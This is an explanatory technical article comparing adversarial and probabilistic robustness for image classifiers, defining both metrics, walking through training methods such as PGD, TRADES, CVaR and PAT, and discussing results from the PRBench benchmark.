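# How to compare adversarial and probabilistic robustness training fairly

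## Robustness to the worst perturbation and to random perturbations

In machine learning, robustness is a model's ability to keep giving the correct answer when its input changes slightly. Researchers train image classifiers for robustness in two main ways. Adversarial training prepares a model for the most damaging small change an attacker could find. A newer group of methods prepares it for random changes, such as camera sensor noise. Each approach has its own metric, and the same model can score close to 100% on one and zero on the other, so a comparison has to begin with what each metric measures.

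An image classifier takes an image's pixel values, x, and computes a score for each label on a fixed list, such as cat, ship or truck. Its prediction, f(x), is the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to lower a loss L(x, y; θ), a number that is small when the model gives the true label y a high probability and large otherwise. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images for which f(x) = y.

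### Perturbations and adversarial examples

A perturbation δ is a set of small numbers, one added to each pixel value of an image. Researchers limit its size with a norm ball of radius γ, the set of all perturbations whose size ‖δ‖ is at most γ. The usual measure of size for images is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains that an ℓ∞ limit allows all pixels to change at once, but none by more than the radius. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, a common choice of radius is 8/255, or about 0.03.

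Using the ball assumes that changes this small don't alter the image's true class. The ball also doesn't represent real attacks well, and Carlini and colleagues call it "highly limited". They still defend it because it is precise enough to test against, and because a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too. However, robustness inside the ball doesn't guarantee robustness to those attacks.

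An adversarial example is a perturbed image inside the ball that the model misclassifies. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to two independent groups. Biggio and colleagues showed that small malicious changes to inputs could make support vector machines and neural networks misclassify them. Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and introduced the term "adversarial examples".

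Papers define "misclassifies" in different ways. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) points out that some authors compare the prediction on the perturbed image with the prediction on the clean one, while others compare it with the true label. Under the first convention, a network that gives the same wrong answer everywhere counts as perfectly robust. Comparisons of training methods generally use the true label.

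### The two definitions

Adversarial robustness (AR) starts from a search. For each test image, an attack looks for the perturbation in the ball that raises the loss the most:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \gamma} L(x+\delta, y; \theta)$$

AR is the share of all test images for which the model still predicts y at x + δ*. An image that the model misclassifies without any perturbation counts as a failure, because the ball includes the zero perturbation.

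The loss is a stand-in for classification error here, and the perturbation with the highest loss does not always change the label. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, therefore write the definition directly in terms of errors: an image scores 1 if no perturbation in the ball produces a wrong label, and 0 otherwise. AR thus takes the worst case over perturbations and the average over images. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) draws attention to the averaging over images. A robust accuracy of 90% does not show which images are easiest to attack, or how small a change would break them.

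Probabilistic robustness (PR) replaces the search with a draw. Somebody states a distribution Pr(· | x) from which perturbations come, and the PR of an image is the probability that the prediction is correct under such a perturbation:

$$PR(x,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim Pr(\cdot \mid x),\ \|\delta\| \le \gamma}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(x+\delta) = y\}\big]$$

The symbol 𝟙 is 1 when the prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong, so the expectation is the long-run fraction of random perturbations under which the prediction is right. The distribution can be the same for every image, such as uniform noise over the whole ball, or it can depend on x, as when a sensor is noisier in the dark parts of a scene. Averaging the expectation over test images gives a single number for the model.

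Webb, Rainforth and colleagues introduced the measure in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), a paper for the 2019 ICLR conference. They were reacting to formal verification, which tries to prove that no counterexample exists and gives a yes or a no. They asked instead how probable a violation is under an "input model", their term for the distribution of inputs under consideration. Their measure is the probability of failure, while later work, such as Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir's *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), reports one minus that probability, so that higher is better. *PROVEN* (2018), which appeared a month after the paper by Webb and colleagues, developed a similar idea by extending existing worst-case certificates to noise with a known distribution.

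In *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, Zhao (2025) groups AR with questions about whether an adversarial example exists, how large the ball can grow before one appears, and which one raises the loss most. PR concerns how likely an adversarial example is to occur. Using random draws does not by itself make a measure probabilistic, since many attacks start from random points but still search for one worst perturbation.

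### One image, two verdicts

Suppose a model classifies an image correctly, but 1 in every 1,000 random perturbations changes the label. The image has a PR of 0.999. If an attack finds one of those perturbations, the image counts as a failure and contributes nothing to AR, just like an image on which half of all random perturbations cause an error.

For any one image, the worst-case score cannot exceed PR. If the ball contains no bad perturbation, both equal 1, and if it contains any, the worst-case score is 0 and PR is at least 0. Wang, Zhang and colleagues prove the corresponding inequality for whole datasets, AR ≤ PR, which holds as long as both averages use the same images and the same ball.

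A linear classifier shows how a perturbation can be very rare and still easy to find. A two-class linear classifier for small colour images (32 by 32 pixels, three colour channels) multiplies each of the 3,072 pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose all the weights have the same size w, some positive and some negative. An attacker who changes every pixel value by the full γ in the harmful direction shifts the total by 3,072wγ. Uniform noise pushes some pixel values in the harmful direction and others the opposite way, so most of the effect cancels and the shift has a standard deviation of only 32wγ, which is 96 times smaller than the attacker's shift.

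Under the usual normal approximation, an image with a PR of 0.999 is 3.09 of those standard deviations from the point where the label flips. The attacker therefore needs to change each pixel by about 3% of the permitted amount, or roughly a quarter of one grey level at a radius of 8/255.

Equal weights favor the attacker most, but the effect also occurs in less regular cases. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives a linear example with 2,500 inputs in which the classifier tolerates random noise at least 15 times larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation. For deep networks, which are not linear, *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) derives bounds that depend on how sharply the decision boundary curves. These bounds support earlier experimental observations that networks vulnerable to worst-case perturbations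 can be fairly robust to random noise.

The same network can have a much higher PR than AR. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of robustness training methods, includes a ResNet-18 (a common mid-sized network) with standard training on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its clean accuracy is 94.85%. Under uniform noise of radius 0.03, its PR is 97.64%, counting only images that it classifies correctly without noise. Under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks, its AR is 0.0%. Whether this is a good model depends on whether it will face random noise or deliberate attacks.

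### Who needs which measure

The worst-case measure is most clearly appropriate when somebody gains from an error. A spammer wants a filter to pass a message, and a malware author wants a detector to classify a program as benign. Such people search for perturbations that cause errors and often need only one, so the rarity of these perturbations gives little protection.

Carlini and colleagues have a second argument, which doesn't assume an attacker. Random testing is bad at finding rare failures: if a system fails once in a billion times, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing it. If a determined search for failures finds none, that is strong evidence that chance won't produce one either. This is a good argument that a model that passes a strong enough search is also safe from noise inside the ball. But a model that fails the search may still be safe from noise,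 and the ResNet-18 above suggests that this is not unusual.

The argument for PR starts from the fact that most models fail on at least some images. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of an autonomous vehicle. Nobody is likely to train a perfectly robust one, or to prove its robustness formally if they did. The manufacturer still has to decide whether to deploy the network, and for that decision, a probability of failure that can be compared with an acceptable level of risk is more useful than knowing that a counterexample exists. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) argue that training a model against every perturbation reduces its accuracy on ordinary images to guard against a few rare events. They propose training for robustness to most perturbations instead, with a tolerance ρ for the fraction that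 may fail.

Ranking models by AR can also pick the wrong one. Wang, Webb and Rainforth imagine choosing a network to read medical scans from several hospitals whose machines add different amounts of noise. One candidate is adversarially robust on 80% of images, but noise often makes it misclassify the other 20%. Another withstands 95% of random perturbations overall but is adversarially robust on far fewer images. If noise makes the first network misclassify that 20% half the time, its PR over all images is 90%. It would rank first by AR, but patients would be better off with the second. Wang, Webb and Rainforth call the two measures complementary and do not conclude that PR should replace AR.

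The weak point of PR is that it depends on a distribution of perturbations, and in practice hardly anybody knows the true one. Uniform and Gaussian noise are conventional choices. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) shows how much PR can vary with the choice. A ResNet-18 tested on images of colorectal tissue had a clean accuracy of 90.68%, but its PR was 77.03% under changes of colour saturation, 66.03% under defocus and 40.20% under motion blur. These drops occurred without an attacker, so a high PR under gentle pixel noise should not reassure a hospital whose main problem is motion blur from moving slides.

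Wang, Zhang and colleagues address the same difficulty by taking the lowest PR over a set of plausible distributions. Their measure lies between AR and ordinary PR. If the set includes every distribution, even those that put all their weight on a single perturbation, the measure equals AR. AR can therefore be seen as PR without any assumptions about where perturbations come from, and the reliability of a PR figure depends on the evidence for the assumptions it adds.

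People who certify real systems already make this choice case by case. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) describes a track detector's safety case, which splits robustness into malicious attacks and natural variation such as sensor noise. The safety case includes an argument that attacks are not relevant to this use, which a team with safety, AI and domain expertise must approve. The EU's AI Act also separates the two concerns. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 calls for high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in their environment, while paragraph 5 deals with attacks and names adversarial examples. Neither paragraph prescribes a metric.

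### What a comparison has to report

A training method can do well on one of these measures by giving way on another, or by consuming far more computing time. PRBench therefore reports five things for each model, and a fair comparison needs all of them:

- Clean accuracy shows how well the model does on ordinary images, and so what a method gives up there in exchange for robustness.
- AR shows how many test images survive an attack that searches for the worst perturbation, and needs the radius and the attack stated beside it.
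- PR shows how often predictions stay correct under random perturbations, and needs the radius and the distribution.
- The generalisation gap is the value of a measure on the training set minus its value on the test set; a large gap means that much of the robustness a model shows on its training images does not carry over to new ones.
- Training cost, usually in seconds per epoch (one pass through the training images), shows what the method demands in computation, which can be many times the cost of standard training.

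## The training methods being compared

All the methods compared here process images in small batches, computing a loss on each batch and shifting the parameters θ slightly in the direction that lowers it. They differ in which versions of an image enter the loss (clean, randomly perturbed or attacked) and in how the loss combines them. PRBench (Zhang et al.) sorts them into standard training, adversarial training, risk-based training and a "hybrid" that adapts adversarial training to raise probabilistic robustness (PR).

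Nearly all the losses build on cross-entropy. A network's raw scores, known as logits, pass through a function called softmax, which turns them into probabilities p(x) that add up to 1. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the true label's probability:

$$L_{CE}(p(x), y) = -\ln p_y(x)$$

The loss is 0.36 when the model assigns the true label a probability of 0.7, and 0.92 when it assigns 0.4. When the model misclassifies an image, some other label has at least as much probability as the true one, so the true label's probability is at most 0.5 and the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69.

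Standard training minimises the average cross-entropy over the n clean training images:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{CE}(p(x_i), y_i)$$

Each update requires one forward pass through the network to compute the predictions and one backward pass to compute the gradient (how fast the loss would change with each parameter).

### PGD adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the clean image with the most damaging perturbation in the ball:

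$$\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\gamma} L_{CE}(p(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

The outer minimisation is ordinary training. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current model. Nobody can solve it exactly for a deep network, because the loss has many separate peaks inside the ball. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack made of several small steps. Aleksander Madry and colleagues established the training method based on this attack, also called PGD, in 2018.

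A backward pass can also compute how the loss changes with each pixel value while the parameters stay fixed. One PGD step uses that gradient as follows:

$$\delta_t = \Pi_{[-\gamma,\gamma]}\Big(\delta_{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L_{CE}(p(x+\delta_{t-1}), y)\big)\Big)$$

The sign function reduces each pixel's gradient to +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the same amount α in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss is roughly linear over such a short distance, no other step of that size raises it more. The projection Π brings the perturbation back into the ball by setting any value above γ to γ and any value below −γ to −γ. A further clip keeps the pixel values themselves between 0 and 1.

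On most of its datasets, PRBench uses a radius of 8/255, a step of 2/255 and ten steps. If a pixel starts unperturbed and its gradient stays positive, its perturbation reaches 8/255 after four steps, and projection returns it to 8/255 after each later step. Ten steps cover 20/255 in total, which is enough to move a pixel the 16/255 from one edge of the ball to the other. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the step is 1.25/255, so ten steps can take a pixel from the centre to either edge but not from one edge to the other. MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, is an easier task, so PRBench uses a radius of 0.3 and a step of 0.1.

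After the last step, the program freezes δ and makes one ordinary update on x + δ. The clean image does not enter the loss. Wang, Webb and Rainforth point out that the attack gives only a lower bound on the inner maximum, because a worse perturbation than the one it finds may exist. PGD training therefore minimises an underestimate of the worst-case loss, and how close the estimate is depends on the attack.

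### Adding a penalty for inconsistent predictions

PGD's loss depends only on the true label's probability at the perturbed image. Four other adversarial methods also penalise differences between the predictions on the clean and the perturbed image. Two of them measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities p and q agree and grows as they separate:

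$$KL(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The other two use the squared distance, the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities. In the form that PRBench gives, with λ as the weight of the penalty, the losses are:

$$\text{TRADES:}\quad L_{CE}(p(x), y) + \lambda\, KL(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta))$$

$$\text{MART:}\quad L_{CE}(p(x+\delta), y) + \lambda\,(1-p_y(x))\, KL(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta))$$

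$$\text{ALP:}\quad L_{CE}(p(x+\delta), y) + \lambda\,\|p(x+\delta)-p(x)\|_2^2$$

$$\text{CLP:}\quad L_{CE}(p(x), y) + \lambda\,\|p(x+\delta)-p(x)\|_2^2$$

They treat the same image differently. Suppose a three-class model gives a clean image probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, with the true class first, and an attack changes these to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The cross-entropy is 0.36 on the clean image and 0.92 on the perturbed one. The KL divergence between the two predictions is 0.21, and the squared distance is 0.18.

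PGD's loss is 0.92. PRBench sets TRADES's λ to 6, so the TRADES loss is the clean cross-entropy plus six times the divergence, or 1.61. More than three quarters of that comes from the divergence penalty. The true label appears only in the clean term, so TRADES trains the model to classify clean images correctly and to keep its prediction, right or wrong, when the image changes.

MART adds to PGD's loss a consistency penalty scaled by 1 − p_y(x). That factor is 0.3 here, and with PRBench's λ of 5 the total loss is 1.23. The factor would be 0.01 for an image whose true label the model gives a probability of 0.99, and 0.8 for one whose true label gets 0.2. MART thus concentrates the penalty on images that the model gets wrong or nearly wrong without any attack.

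Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) and clean logit pairing (CLP) differ only in the first term. With λ = 1, the losses in the example are 1.10 and 0.54. Despite the names, PRBench's formulas compare the softmax probabilities, not the logits. This limits the penalty, since the squared distance between two sets of probabilities cannot exceed 2. On four of the seven datasets (SVHN, MNIST, TinyImageNet and ImageNet-50), PRBench lowers ALP's λ to 0.01, so the formula's penalty can add at most 0.02 to the loss. On those datasets ALP is practically the same as PGD, so a difference between their scores is weak evidence about the effect of pairing.

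PGD, MART, ALP and CLP search for the perturbation that most raises the cross-entropy, while TRADES searches for the one that most raises the KL divergence from the clean prediction, without using the true label. The TRADES search has to start from a slightly perturbed copy of the clean image, because the divergence is at its minimum, with a gradient of zero, when the clean and perturbed images are identical.

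TRADES and PGD therefore differ in both the search and the training loss, so if one scores better, comparing them cannot show which difference is responsible. Zhang and colleagues added KL-PGD to PRBench to separate the two. It generates perturbations as TRADES does and trains on them with PGD's plain cross-entropy. Any gap between KL-PGD and PGD comes from the search, while any gap between KL-PGD and TRADES comes from the loss. They describe KL-PGD as a diagnostic variant, but it can also be used as a training method.

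The two searches differ most on images that the model misclassifies before any attack. Suppose a model gives a picture of a cat a probability of 0.8 for dog and 0.2 for cat. A search on cross-entropy lowers the 0.2. A search on KL divergence moves the prediction away from its current value, and with only two classes the largest possible change is usually toward cat. KL-PGD may then train on a perturbed image that is easier than the clean one. It therefore attacks the model's hardest images less strongly than PGD does, even though both use the same training loss.

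### Training on the average random perturbation

Risk-based methods do without an attack. They draw perturbations from a distribution and train on a statistic of the resulting losses. PRBench writes the general objective as

$$\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathcal{R}\big(L_{CE}(p(x+\delta), y)\big)\Big],\quad \delta\sim Pr(\cdot\mid x)$$

where 𝓡 stands for the statistic, which the definition applies to the losses over random perturbations of one image.

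The simplest choice is the mean, and PRBench calls the resulting method corruption training. Robey and colleagues trace the practice of adding noise to training inputs to work by Holmström and Koistinen in 1992. Wang, Webb and Rainforth justified it in terms of robustness. They began with the probability of error under random perturbation, averaged over the data, which is one minus PR over all images. Training cannot lower that quantity directly, because a small change in the parameters usually changes no predicted labels, so the gradient gives no direction. Replacing the error count with cross-entropy solves this and makes the objective the mean loss under noise.

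Estimating a mean normally takes many samples, but Wang, Webb and Rainforth found that one random perturbation per image is often enough. A few fragile images with large losses account for most of the total loss, so a poor estimate for a robust image, whose loss is tiny, hardly matters. The single-sample estimates are also unbiased (right on average), so their errors largely cancel over a large dataset. Training therefore adds fresh noise to each image before a standard update and takes about as much computation as standard training. PRBench draws the noise uniformly from the ball by default and also trains versions with Gaussian and Laplace noise, limited to the same radius.

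A single draw rarely hits a rare failure. If an image has a PR of 0.999, corruption training draws 100 perturbations of it over 100 epochs, with about a 10% chance that at least one causes an error. Perturbations that nearly cause an error also raise the cross-entropy, so they provide some training signal, but most of the perturbations drawn are already harmless.

### Training on the tail of the losses

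Robey and colleagues aim to give those rare failures more influence without training only on the worst case. For a general loss, their tolerance ρ for failures defines a quantile u, the smallest number that the loss exceeds on no more than a fraction ρ of perturbations. Training would then lower u and ignore the losses on the worst fraction ρ of perturbations.

Quantiles are hard to optimise because they are neither smooth nor convex. Robey and colleagues therefore use the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that is the tightest convex upper bound on the quantile. For a continuous distribution of losses, CVaR is the average of the worst fraction ρ. Using it changes the training objective, because CVaR depends on how large those worst losses are and the quantile does not.

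The variational formula computes the tail average without sorting the losses:

$$CVaR_{1-\rho}(L) = \inf_{t}\left\{\,t + \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-t,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

The subscript is 1 − ρ, following the finance convention of labeling CVaR by the share of outcomes below the tail. At ρ = 1 the formula gives the mean loss, so corruption training is a special case. As ρ approaches zero, the formula approaches the worst loss the distribution can produce.

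Suppose a program draws 20 perturbations of an image, the number that PRBench uses, and gets twelve losses of 0.1, four of 0.2, two of 0.5, one of 1.4 and one of 2.6. The mean is 0.35. With ρ = 0.1, the tail consists of the two largest losses, whose average is 2.0. The formula gives the same answer. At t = 1.0, the two largest losses exceed t by 0.4 and 1.6, so the mean excess over all 20 samples is 0.1. Dividing by ρ gives 1.0, and adding t gives 2.0. The expression is higher at t = 0.2 and t = 2.0, where it equals 2.3.

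The algorithm finds t by taking small steps, separately for each image. It draws M perturbations, counts how many losses are at least t, and computes

$$g = 1 - \frac{\text{number of losses}\ \ge t}{\rho M}$$

It then subtracts a small multiple of g from t. With M = 20 and ρ = 0.1, the denominator is 2. If three losses lie above t, g is negative and t rises; if only one does, t falls. After one or more such steps, the program updates the network with the gradient of the losses above t and ignores the others, which in the example are 18 of the 20. Robey and colleagues emphasise that finding t is a convex problem for any network, while the inner maximisation in adversarial training is not.

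The number of samples limits how small a tail the method can use. With 20 samples, the smallest tail is a single loss, or 5% of the total. For any ρ of 0.05 or less, the best t yields the largest of the 20 losses, so 0.05 and 0.01 give the same training target. Robey and colleagues chose ρ by cross-validation, comparing results on held-out data.

The largest of 20 random losses is far below the loss an attack would find. In the linear classifier of the previous section, the score shift from uniform noise had a standard deviation 1/96 the size of the attacker's shift. The most harmful of 20 random draws shifts the score by about 1.9 standard deviations on average, so CVaR training prepares that classifier for shifts about 2% as large as an attacker's. Lowering ρ barely helps, because the samples still come from random noise.

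Tianle Zhang and colleagues proposed a related method in 2024, PRASS (short for "probabilistic risk-averse robust learning with stochastic search"). It replaces CVaR with the entropic value at risk (EVaR), which uses all the samples and gives large losses exponentially more weight. With ρ again as the share of the tail, the definition that PRBench gives is

$$EVaR(L) = \inf_{s>0}\ \frac{1}{s}\ln\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{sL}]}{\rho}\right)$$

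For the 20 losses above and ρ = 0.1, the best s is a little over 2.2 and EVaR is 2.35, between the tail average of 2.0 and the maximum of 2.6. In an update, EVaR would give the largest loss about 87% of the weight, the second largest 6%, and the remaining 18 a combined 7%. CVaR would give the two largest losses half the weight each.

PRBench's definition of EVaR divides by ρ, but its training objective sets the level to 1 − ρ. If both are taken literally, a small ρ would give something close to the plain mean, which is the opposite of the intended effect, so anyone implementing EVaR from the paper should check the convention for ρ. PRBench also groups PRASS and CVaR in its comparison because they are so similar, so its CVaR scores are not separate evidence about PRASS.

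### AT-PR: training on the widest misclassified region

Two further methods aim at PR but still search for adversarial examples, as adversarial training does. Yi Zhang, Yuhang Chen and colleagues presented the first, AT-PR, at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025. AT-PR looks for wide regions of failure. Zhao describes the search as finding an adversarial example at the centre of the largest ball in which every input is misclassified. PGD, by contrast, looks for the highest loss it can find, even if that peak is so narrow that random noise would almost never hit it. Removing a failure that occurs once in a thousand draws can restore an image's AR, but it raises the image's PR by only 0.001.

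With k for the radius of that smaller ball, PRBench writes the objective as

$$\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\gamma,\ PR(x+\delta,\,k)=0} k\Big]$$

The condition PR(x + δ, k) = 0 means that the model is wrong everywhere within a distance k of x + δ. Solving this exactly is intractable, so AT-PR works through a short list of candidates:

1. It runs PGD several times from different starting points. PRBench uses five candidates, which ideally end on different peaks.
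2. From each adversarial example it follows the gradient to the nearest decision boundary, where the label changes, and records the distance.
3. It keeps the example with the largest distance, as the centre of the widest misclassified region.
4. It trains the network on that example.

In PRBench's table of losses, AT-PR's loss uses the clean image, but the paper's text describes training on the example the search selects. Only the text's version makes sense, because otherwise the search would have no effect on the update.

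The radius k is a rough substitute for the share of perturbations that cause an error. A long, thin region can contain many perturbations and still have a small k. The link is weaker in high dimensions. For a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values, a misclassified cube with 99% of the full ball's radius would contain less than one ten-trillionth of the ball's volume. AT-PR relies on k rising and falling with the true share of failures, which is plausible when the decision boundary is fairly flat, but not guaranteed. It also chooses only among the examples that PGD supplies, which are selected for high loss. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, who proposed the second method, call AT-PR's boundary search a heuristic and offer theirs as a principled alternative.

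### PAT: sampling adversarial examples and weighting them

That alternative is Probabilistic Adversarial Training (PAT). It starts from two probability distributions over images. The distance distribution, p_dis, is Gaussian noise around the clean image x, so it favours images close to x. The victim distribution, p_vic, favours images on which the model's loss is high, wherever they are. Adversarial examples occur where both are high, and multiplying the two gives an adversarial distribution:

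$$p_{adv}(x') \propto \exp\big(c_2\,L_{CE}(p(x'),y) - c_1\|x'-x\|_2^2\big)$$

The constants c₁ and c₂ set how much closeness and loss count. If training can push p_dis and p_vic apart, fewer images satisfy both conditions. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir turn this into a lower bound on PR under the noise p_dis:

$$PR \ge 1 - \frac{\ln Z_{vic} - H(p_{dis}) - KL(p_{dis}\,\|\,p_{vic})}{c_2\,m}$$

Here Z_vic is the constant that makes p_vic sum to 1, H is the entropy of the noise, which training cannot change, and m is the smallest cross-entropy of any misclassified input. The bound rises when the KL divergence minus ln Z_vic rises.

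The bound is simpler than it looks. Its proof shows that the numerator equals c₂ times the mean loss under the noise, so that

$$PR \ge 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_{dis}}[L_{CE}]}{m}$$

Every misclassified perturbation has a loss of at least m, so the share of misclassified perturbations times m cannot exceed the mean loss. Since m is at least 0.69, the mean loss of 0.35 in the example with 20 samples guarantees a PR of just under 50%. But at least 18 of those 20 predictions are correct, because their losses are below 0.69, so the bound can be very loose.

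The simpler form also shows that the bound depends on the mean loss under Gaussian noise. Corruption training with Gaussian noise minimises this same loss, so the bound alone gives no reason to prefer PAT. Any advantage must come from how PAT chooses its samples.

PAT draws its samples by Langevin dynamics. It starts from a completely random image, then repeats the same update 100 times, adding a little Gaussian noise and taking a gradient step that raises the loss and reduces the distance to x. PAT keeps the perturbation small by penalizing this distance, whereas PGD sets a hard limit.

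These samples have higher losses than ordinary noise, because p_adv multiplies the density of each image by exp(c₂L). The theoretical version of PAT corrects for this by weighting each sample in proportion to exp(−c₂L). As the number of samples per image grows, the weighted gradient converges to the gradient of the mean loss under noise. This version therefore has the same objective as corruption training, but it samples harmful perturbations more often and gives each one less weight.

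The practical version cannot afford many samples per image. It draws one perturbation for each of 256 images in a batch and normalises the weights across the batch. Correct weights would now need an extra factor for each image, the mean of exp(c₂L) under the noise. That factor is large for vulnerable images and would compensate for the small weights of their high-loss samples, but computing it is intractable. Without it, the weights would fall hardest on the very images that need training. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir warn of "catastrophic weight collapse", in which the easiest images take over the update. They therefore replace c₂ = 0.42 in the weights with a smoothing factor β = 0.001:

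$$w \propto \exp(-\beta\,L_{CE})$$

Under the original exponent, an image with a loss of 10 would have 1.5% of the weight of an image with a loss near zero. With β it has 99%. The paper argues that the remaining reduction still discourages overfitting to outliers and mislabelled images. But a 1% reduction at a loss of 10 is tiny, so PAT with these weights is almost the same as PAT without them, which the paper also tests. If the two versions score differently, ordinary variation between training runs could easily explain it.

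A weaker guarantee survives the change. For large batches and an exact sampler, the authors show that practical PAT follows the gradient of an exponential average of the loss, with an exponent s = c₂ − β and slightly less weight on vulnerable images:

$$R_s = \frac{1}{s}\ln \mathbb{E}_{p_{dis}}\big[e^{sL}\big]$$

PR is still at least 1 − R_s/m. The expression resembles the one inside EVaR, but its exponent is fixed at 0.419, which is much smaller. For the 20 example losses it gives 0.45, a little above the mean of 0.35, and the guaranteed PR drops from just under 50% to 36%.

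The experimental settings don't fit the assumption of an exact sampler, however. With PAT's step size of 0.3, standard Langevin dynamics would add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.77 at each step, but PAT uses 0.001. With so little noise, PAT is close to plain gradient ascent on the loss with a penalty for distance. In practice, it is probably closer to adversarial training than its theory suggests.

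### The methods side by side

In the table, one pass means a forward and a backward pass for one image. The adversarial methods use ten attack steps, as in PRBench, followed by one pass on each image that enters the loss. TRADES and KL-PGD also need a forward pass to record the clean prediction before the attack. The count for CVaR assumes one step for the threshold t, and each further step adds 20 forward passes. PRBench's measured training times broadly follow these counts.

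| Method | Perturbation | Loss | Passes per image and update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | Cross-entropy on the clean image | 1 |
| PGD | Search for the highest cross-entropy | Cross-entropy on the perturbed image | 11 |
| TRADES | Search for the largest KL divergence from the clean prediction | Clean cross-entropy plus KL penalty | 12 |
| MART | Same search as PGD | Perturbed cross-entropy plus KL penalty, larger for images with low confidence in the true label | 12 |
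| ALP | Same search as PGD | Perturbed cross-entropy plus squared-distance penalty | 12 |
| CLP | Same search as PGD | Clean cross-entropy plus squared-distance penalty | 12 |
| KL-PGD | Same search as TRADES | Cross-entropy on the perturbed image | 11 |
| Corruption training | One random draw | Cross-entropy on the perturbed image | 1 |
| CVaR | 20 random draws | Average of the worst fraction ρ of the losses | 20 |
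| PRASS | Several random draws | Entropic value at risk of the losses | 1 per draw |
| AT-PR | Five PGD searches, then a search for the boundary from each | Cross-entropy at the centre of the widest misclassified region | 51 with ten-step searches, plus the boundary searches |
| PAT | One Langevin sample after 100 steps | Cross-entropy with weights that fall slightly as the loss rises | 101 |

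## Earlier comparisons and the PRBench study of 229 models

By 2025, four papers had proposed training methods aimed at probabilistic robustness (PR): corruption training, CVaR, PRASS and AT-PR. They did not settle whether these methods raise PR more than adversarial training does. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give three reasons in *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?*, which presents PRBench. The four papers used different metrics, and none covered clean accuracy, adversarial robustness, PR, generalisation and efficiency together. They tested only a few adversarial training methods, despite anecdotal evidence that adversarial training also raises PR. There was also no common theory of how well the methods generalise.

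### What the earlier papers compared

Wang, Webb and Rainforth, who proposed corruption training, were mainly interested in generalisation. They contrasted the mean loss under random noise with adversarial risk, which is the mean worst-case loss. To show how badly adversarial risk can generalise, they cited a CIFAR-10 result by Schmidt and colleagues in which adversarial accuracy was 97% on the training images but 47% on the test images.

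Their theory gives upper bounds on the generalisation gap for a network of size d. The bound grows in proportion to √d for adversarial risk, but only to log d for risk under noise. If the network becomes 100 times larger, the adversarial bound becomes ten times larger, while the noise bound rises by a fixed amount. The real gaps may be much smaller than these bounds. The bounds also cover two different measures, so they don't compare two training methods on the same measure. A network can lose much of its adversarial robustness (AR) between training and test images and still resist nearly all random noise. On CIFAR-10, PRBench's PGD-trained network loses a third of its AR, but its probabilistic robustness (PR) on test images is 99.63%.

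The complaint about too few adversarial methods applies least to the paper by Robey and colleagues, who compared CVaR with five: PGD, TRADES, MART, single-step FGSM, and DALE, which comes from an earlier paper by Robey and others. Their other baselines were standard training, training on noisy images, and two methods that, like CVaR, aim between the average and the worst case. They used MNIST with a radius of 0.3, and CIFAR-10 and SVHN with a radius of 8/255. For each model they reported clean accuracy, accuracy under a PGD attack, average accuracy over 100 uniform random perturbations per image, and ProbAcc, the share of images whose own PR is at least 1 − ρ.

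The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results, in percent.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under noise | Accuracy under PGD attack | ProbAcc(0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.38 | 91.31 | 1.25 | 79.17 |
| Training on noisy images | 94.21 | 91.15 | 1.08 | 79.19 |
| PGD | 84.38 | 84.15 | 47.07 | 82.32 |
| TRADES | 80.42 | 80.25 | 48.54 | 78.65 |
| DALE | 84.83 | 84.69 | 50.02 | 82.90 |
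| CVaR | 93.82 | 93.77 | 0.71 | 88.55 |

On CIFAR-10, CVaR kept almost all the accuracy of standard training and had the highest ProbAcc(0.01), but it gave almost no protection against attacks. It led DALE, the best baseline on ProbAcc(0.01), by 5.65 points, although the paper's text reports a lead of more than six. The lead was 1.8 points on SVHN and 0.2 on MNIST.

Robey and colleagues' results appear to clearly favor CVaR on PR, but PRBench reports the opposite order, with a ProbAcc(0.01) on CIFAR-10 of 92.56% for CVaR and 98.01% for PGD. The two studies' scores aren't directly comparable, because Robey and colleagues count every test image while PRBench counts only those that the model classifies correctly without noise.

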